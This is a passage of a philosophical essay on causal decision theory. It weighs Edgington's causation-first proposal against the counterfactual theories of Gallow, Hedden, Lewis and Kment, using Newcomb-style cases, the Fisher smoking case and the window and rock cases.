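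These totals match EDT's, so the repaired theory recommends one-boxing. It treats the Fisher case differently because the smoker's choice doesn't affect whether she gets cancer, whereas the agent gets the million only if she picks up the box.

How the predictor delivers the money shouldn't matter. Suppose the predictor has already paid the million into her bank account if it foresaw that she would leave the thousand, and she now has only to decide whether to take the thousand. Neither choice causes her to have the million, so the repaired theory assigns 1,000 to taking the thousand and 0 to leaving it. A two-boxer would take the thousand in both versions, and an evidential theorist would leave it in both. Only the repaired theory's advice depends on how the money is delivered.

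The repair also leaves out anything the agent values that isn't an effect of her act. Schwarz gives the example of Frank, who cares about speaking the truth for its own sake. Whether he speaks the truth is not a causal consequence of what he says, so a theory that counts only consequences gives this desire no weight. Any version of Edgington's proposal that uses "causal consequence" in the strict sense has this problem.

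A more promising approach is to ask how much better an act would make things than the alternative would. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (2020), develops a theory of this kind as a revision of CDT, not as a defence of Edgington. Gallow thinks an agent should ignore the news an act carries about what the world has already provided, but take into account the news it carries about how much good the act itself would do. To choose between two acts, the agent supposes that she does the first and estimates, on that supposition, how much better it does than the second. She then does the same for the second act, and chooses the act with the higher figure.

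Gallow's method gives smoking 1 and quitting −1 in the Fisher case, since smoking is better by 1 whether or not the agent has the gene. It gives two-boxing 1,000 and one-boxing −1,000, whether the million is in a box or a bank account. The method agrees with CDT in both cases, although, like Edgington's, it evaluates an act by supposing that the agent does it.

The method is less reliable in Murder Lesion. With the illustrative probabilities used earlier, shooting gets −8. If Mary refrains, her probability of having the lesion is only about 0.058, and shooting would have been worth about 8.84, so refraining gets −8.84. Shooting scores slightly higher, so the method favours it. It would favour refraining if her probability of having the lesion, given that she refrains, were above 0.1. Edgington's weights count against shooting whatever that probability is.

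With three or more acts, the comparisons can also go round in a circle, and Ahmed's two buttons are an example. Using the earlier values, and a probability of 0.05 that the agent is a psychopath if she does nothing, the figures in each pair favour:

- doing nothing over A, by 80
- B over doing nothing, by 8
- A over B, by 2

Gallow holds that the agent should follow the strongest of these reasons first and drop any that would complete a circle. Here she drops the preference for A over B, so she should press B and pay the fee. If the two buttons were her only options, she should press A. Gallow accepts that the theory sometimes recommends an act that is worse than another whatever the world is like, and thinks this is the intuitive verdict in some cases.

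So the method gives Edgington the verdict she wanted about the smoker, but it doesn't guarantee the one she wanted about Mary. It also departs from the formula she shared with her opponents. An act's figure is no longer an average of the values of its outcomes, because it depends on what the agent would have achieved by doing something else.

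## Should a causal decision theory speak of causing or of counterfactual dependence?

Edgington asks for a theory that is "up-front about causation", and she takes causing as given, as causal theories of perception and reference do. The agent already has opinions about what causes what, and the theory combines them with her values. Although Edgington's weights are conditional probabilities, she is not reducing causation to conditional probability. In P(A ⇒ C | A), causation is part of the proposition the agent is judging, A ⇒ C.

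Many philosophers would start from counterfactuals instead. Lewis's basic idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), is to explain causal claims by conditionals such as "if event c had not occurred, event e would not have occurred". If that worked, a decision theorist who used counterfactuals would already be talking about causes.

### Causation before counterfactuals

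Edgington's *Causation First* (2011), a companion to the paper on decision, argues that this gets the order wrong. Hoerl, McCormack and Beck recount one of her examples in *Understanding Counterfactuals and Causation*, their introduction to the volume containing it. Someone tosses a coin, it lands heads, and a bystander says, "If I had bet on heads, I would have won." This is true if a bet would have had no effect on the coin. But if the person tossing it is a swindler who can influence how it lands, a bet on heads might have changed the result, and the remark is no longer obviously true.

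The remark and the coin's actual fall are the same in both versions. To decide whether to hold the fall fixed, one must first know whether betting would have affected it. Lewis wanted to explain causal claims by counterfactuals, but if the counterfactuals depend on causal claims, the explanation is circular.

As Hoerl and colleagues point out, the argument is less damaging to philosophers who don't promise a reduction. James Woodward explains "A causes B" by what would happen to B if someone intervened on A, and admits that intervention is itself a causal notion. For instance, whatever changes A must not also change B by a separate route. But one can state the conditions for an intervention without assuming anything about whether A causes B, so Woodward denies that the circle is vicious.

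Counterfactual decision theory relies on causal judgements in the same way. Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* (2024) describes someone who took both boxes from a perfect predictor and left with $1,000. On one reading, if she had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and she would now have a million. On another, the predictor would still have foreseen two boxes and she would have nothing. Many people can hear either as true. Causal theorists need the second reading, which holds fixed everything except her choice and what her choice influences.

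This supports Edgington's claim about priority, since the theorist has to consult causal facts to know which counterfactuals to use. But it does not show that the weights should measure what an act causes, because an agent might use causal knowledge to work out what would happen if she acted, and then base her choice entirely on what would happen.

### Two rocks and a window

Brian Hedden defends that way of choosing in *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023). He argues that causing and counterfactual dependence don't always coincide, and that choice should follow counterfactual dependence. One of his cases, which Gallow retells, concerns an agent who wants a window broken and doesn't care how. Another person's rock is already on its way and will break the window if she does nothing. If she throws her own rock, it will knock the other aside and break the window instead, but throwing takes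 some effort.

Suppose a broken window is worth 10 to her and the effort of throwing is worth −1. The window would break whatever she did, so the counterfactual totals are 9 for throwing and 10 for doing nothing. A theory that counts only what the act brings about also gives 9 for throwing, but it gives 0 for doing nothing, because the other person's rock would break the window in that case.

| | Counterfactual weights | Only what the act brings about |
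|---|---|---|
| Throw | 9 | 9 |
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |

Throwing is plainly a mistake, since she would be paying for something she is going to get anyway. According to Gallow, Hedden accepts that existing causal theories imply she shouldn't throw, but complains that this conflicts with their guiding idea, that acts should be judged by how likely they are to cause good results. Hedden cites only the theories of Lewis and Brian Skyrms as "properly causal", so applying the case to Edgington is a further step. But she is more vulnerable to it than Lewis and Skyrms are, because she put the guiding idea into the weights.

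Céspedes, in *Overdetermination in Intuitive Causal Decision Theory*, found the same problem in a theory close to Edgington's, which weighs each outcome by the unconditional probability that the act will cause it. In one case, Suzy throws badly and Billy throws well, and Billy will throw at the bottle only if Suzy doesn't. Suppose Suzy has a 20% chance of breaking it, Billy has a 90% chance, and a broken bottle is worth 10. Counterfactual weights give Suzy 2 for throwing and 9 for holding back. If holding back doesn't count as causing Billy's success, causal weights give her 2 for throwing and 0 for holding back.

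Edgington could reply that holding back does contribute to the outcome. On her cautious wording, an act need only contribute to bringing something about, and by keeping her own rock out of the way the agent lets the other one reach the window. Doing nothing then has a total of 10. But philosophers disagree about whether omissions are causes, and it would be odd if the agent had to settle that before deciding whether to throw. The reply also fails if the two rocks would hit the window together, because holding back then does nothing to help the other rock. The totals are again 9 for throwing and 0 for doing nothing.

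Her own method for the Fisher case doesn't help either. There she asks about one component and gives the remaining weight to the other outcome. If the component is a broken window, throwing gets 9 and doing nothing gets 0. If it is an unbroken window, neither act brings it about, so both acts get the value of a broken window, and the totals are 9 for throwing and 10 for doing nothing. The advice therefore depends on which component is chosen, whereas in the Fisher case using the same component for both acts was enough to favour smoking.

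CCDT, Mohajeri's general version of Edgington's theory, gives the right answer in Hedden's case. Doing nothing causes the absence of effort, which is part of the outcome "broken window, no effort". By Mohajeri's premise about parts and wholes, doing nothing therefore contributes to the whole outcome, so that outcome gets its full weight and the totals are 9 and 10. But the same premise turns Edgington's weights into ordinary conditional probabilities, so she would get Hedden's case right only by agreeing with EDT.

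### Causing and influencing

Baumgartner and Glynn (2013), in *Introduction to Special Issue on 'Actual Causation'*, summarise Christopher Hitchcock's earlier answer to the question of which causal notion decision theory needs. Simple counterfactual theories of memory, moral responsibility and dispositions all run into counterexamples in which a backup would have produced the same effect. Such cases do not refute a decision theory based on counterfactuals, though one would expect them to. Hitchcock concludes that this theory is not about actual causation, the relation between an event and something it helped to bring about. When deciding, people need a forward-looking notion, causal dependence, and they need actual causation afterwards, when they ask what was responsible for a result.

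Céspedes objects that the difference in time explains little, since anyone deliberating already assumes that her acts lie in the future. This limited point is right, since Edgington's question, whether an act *will* have some causal consequence, is about actual causation and also looks forward.

Without relying on time, Gallow distinguishes causing, which matters for praise and blame, from influence, which matters for choice. *Whether* the agent throws has no influence on *whether* the window breaks, so the breaking is outside her control. But if she throws, her throw causes the breaking, and she will owe the owner a new window.

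The distinction also weakens Edgington's comparison with other causal theories. On a causal theory of perception, a person can see a clock because it causes her experience, even if a projector would have given her the same experience had the clock been missing. The projector is irrelevant to whether she sees the clock, but in Hedden's case the backup is the whole reason not to throw. In a talk at UC Irvine, *What does Philosophy Need from a Theory of Causation?* (2017), Hitchcock went further and argued that a focus on actual causation suits neither decision nor the other concepts with a causal ingredient, including knowledge and perception. If he is right, the other causal theories Edgington cites don't show which causal relation a decision theory should use.

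Gallow argues on historical grounds that Hedden's theory is a version of CDT, not a rival to it. Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, Sobel and Joyce all stated their theories with counterfactuals, and Skyrms accepted a counterfactual formulation. They sometimes wrote loosely about acts that "cause good results", but more often about influence and control. Gallow thinks the name "causal" stuck partly because some of them wanted to leave room for different analyses of influence.

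### Lewis's dependency hypotheses

Lewis's theory shows how influence can enter the formula without appearing as a weight on outcomes. A dependency hypothesis, K, specifies as fully as possible how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. She may not know which hypothesis is true, but it isn't up to her. Lewis evaluates an act by

U(A) = Σ P(K) · V(AK)

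where V(AK) is the value of doing A if K is true. In the window case there is only one hypothesis to consider, that the window will break whatever she does, and the totals are 9 and 10.

The formula also handles things an agent values but does not cause. Gallow works through a second kind of case from Hedden, in which someone can go for a walk before dinner or stay at home. She cares only about the walk and whether dinner includes cake or jello, and the cook has already made one of them. The walk doesn't cause itself, so a theory that counts only causal consequences gives it no value. But V(AK) covers the act as well as its effects. If walk and cake together are worth 4, either alone is worth 2, and cake is as likely as jello, walking gets ½ × 4 + ½ × 2 = 3 and staying gets ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1.

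If Edgington demands only that the theory refer openly to causation, Lewis's formula meets that demand. Lewis went on to analyse the dependency hypotheses as counterfactuals about chances, but Gallow reports that he offered this as a subsidiary and more tentative thesis. Someone who agrees with Edgington that causation comes first can accept the formula and reject the analysis.

The formula still leaves out her other requirement, that the agent should suppose she does the act. To add it, one replaces P(K) with P(K|A). For Lewis, the value of any proposition is the average value of the possible worlds where it is true, weighted by their probabilities given that proposition. One can find the average for the worlds where she does A by first averaging within each hypothesis K, then averaging those results according to how likely each K is given A:

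V(A) = Σ P(K|A) · V(AK)

V(A) is the value that EDT gives to A. In the Fisher case, smoking therefore comes out better if we use P(K), as it did with the counterfactual formula, and quitting comes out better if we use P(K|A). So reading "causation" as influence doesn't give Edgington both her verdicts, because the smoker has to use P(K), while Mary has to use P(K|A) to get a firm verdict against shooting.

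### Putting influence into the weights

Mohajeri glosses the arrow in CCDT as "causally influences", but influence in Gallow's sense can't simply replace causing there. If whether Mary shoots influences whether she hits Alfred, it equally influences whether she doesn't hit him, so hitting and not hitting him would get the same weight. To distinguish them, one would have to add that B happens and would not have happened if the agent had done the alternative.

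Suppose we put this into the additive repair, which values separate components of an outcome. The results are better than they were when the repair counted everything an act brings about:

- In the window case, throwing gets −1 for the effort and doing nothing gets 0.
- In the Fisher case, smoking gets 1 and quitting gets 0.
- In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing gets 1,000 and one-boxing gets 0, whether the predictor puts the million in a box or in a bank account, because she gets it or fails to get it either way.
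- In Murder Lesion, with the earlier probabilities, shooting gets −8 and not shooting gets 0.

These are the verdicts Edgington wanted, but the last one depends on how we describe Mary's values. We could count avoiding a miss as 10 and a miss as 0, instead of counting a miss as −10. This adds 10 to every outcome and doesn't change her preferences. Shooting now gets 0.1 × 10 = 1 for the hit. It gets no credit for avoiding a miss, since she would also have avoided one by not shooting. Not shooting gets that credit only if she would have missed, which has a probability of about 0.058 given that she refrains, so it gets about 0.58. The rule now favours shooting. The rule also reintroduces a counterfactual, "would not have happened if", although Edgington could treat this as another supposition guided by causal judgement.

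### Choices in a deterministic world

Hedden's third kind of case is more favourable to Edgington. In Gallow's presentation, Q is the proposition that the initial state of the universe and the laws of nature together entail that the agent takes bet A. The agent is almost certain that the laws are deterministic.

| | Q is true | Q is false |
|---|---|---|
| Take bet A | wins $1 | loses $10 |
| Take bet B | wins $10 | loses $1 |

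She can't take B and have Q be true, and if she takes A, Q is almost certainly true, so she should expect to win $1 with A and lose $1 with B. B looks $9 better in either column if she treats Q as a fact she can't influence. Edgington's weights favor A because they are assigned on the supposition that the act is performed, and on that supposition taking A brings about the win.

Hedden thinks counterfactuals also favour A. Gallow says this depends on what else would have been different if she had chosen otherwise. If the remote past would have differed microscopically, all versions of CDT favour A. If there would instead have been a small violation of the laws, as Lewis held, the case is more complicated.

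Kment (2023), in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, develops a decision theory for this kind of problem. The agent holds fixed the facts that her decision doesn't causally affect, and asks how likely a good outcome is in possible worlds where those facts hold and she does a given act. Whether she should follow EDT or CDT then depends on whether she thinks the unaffected facts determine what she does. The theory puts causation first, as Edgington wanted, and gives a principled reason for following EDT in some decisions and CDT in others. But that reason doesn't distinguish the smoker's case from Mary's, because the two could have the same beliefs about determinism.
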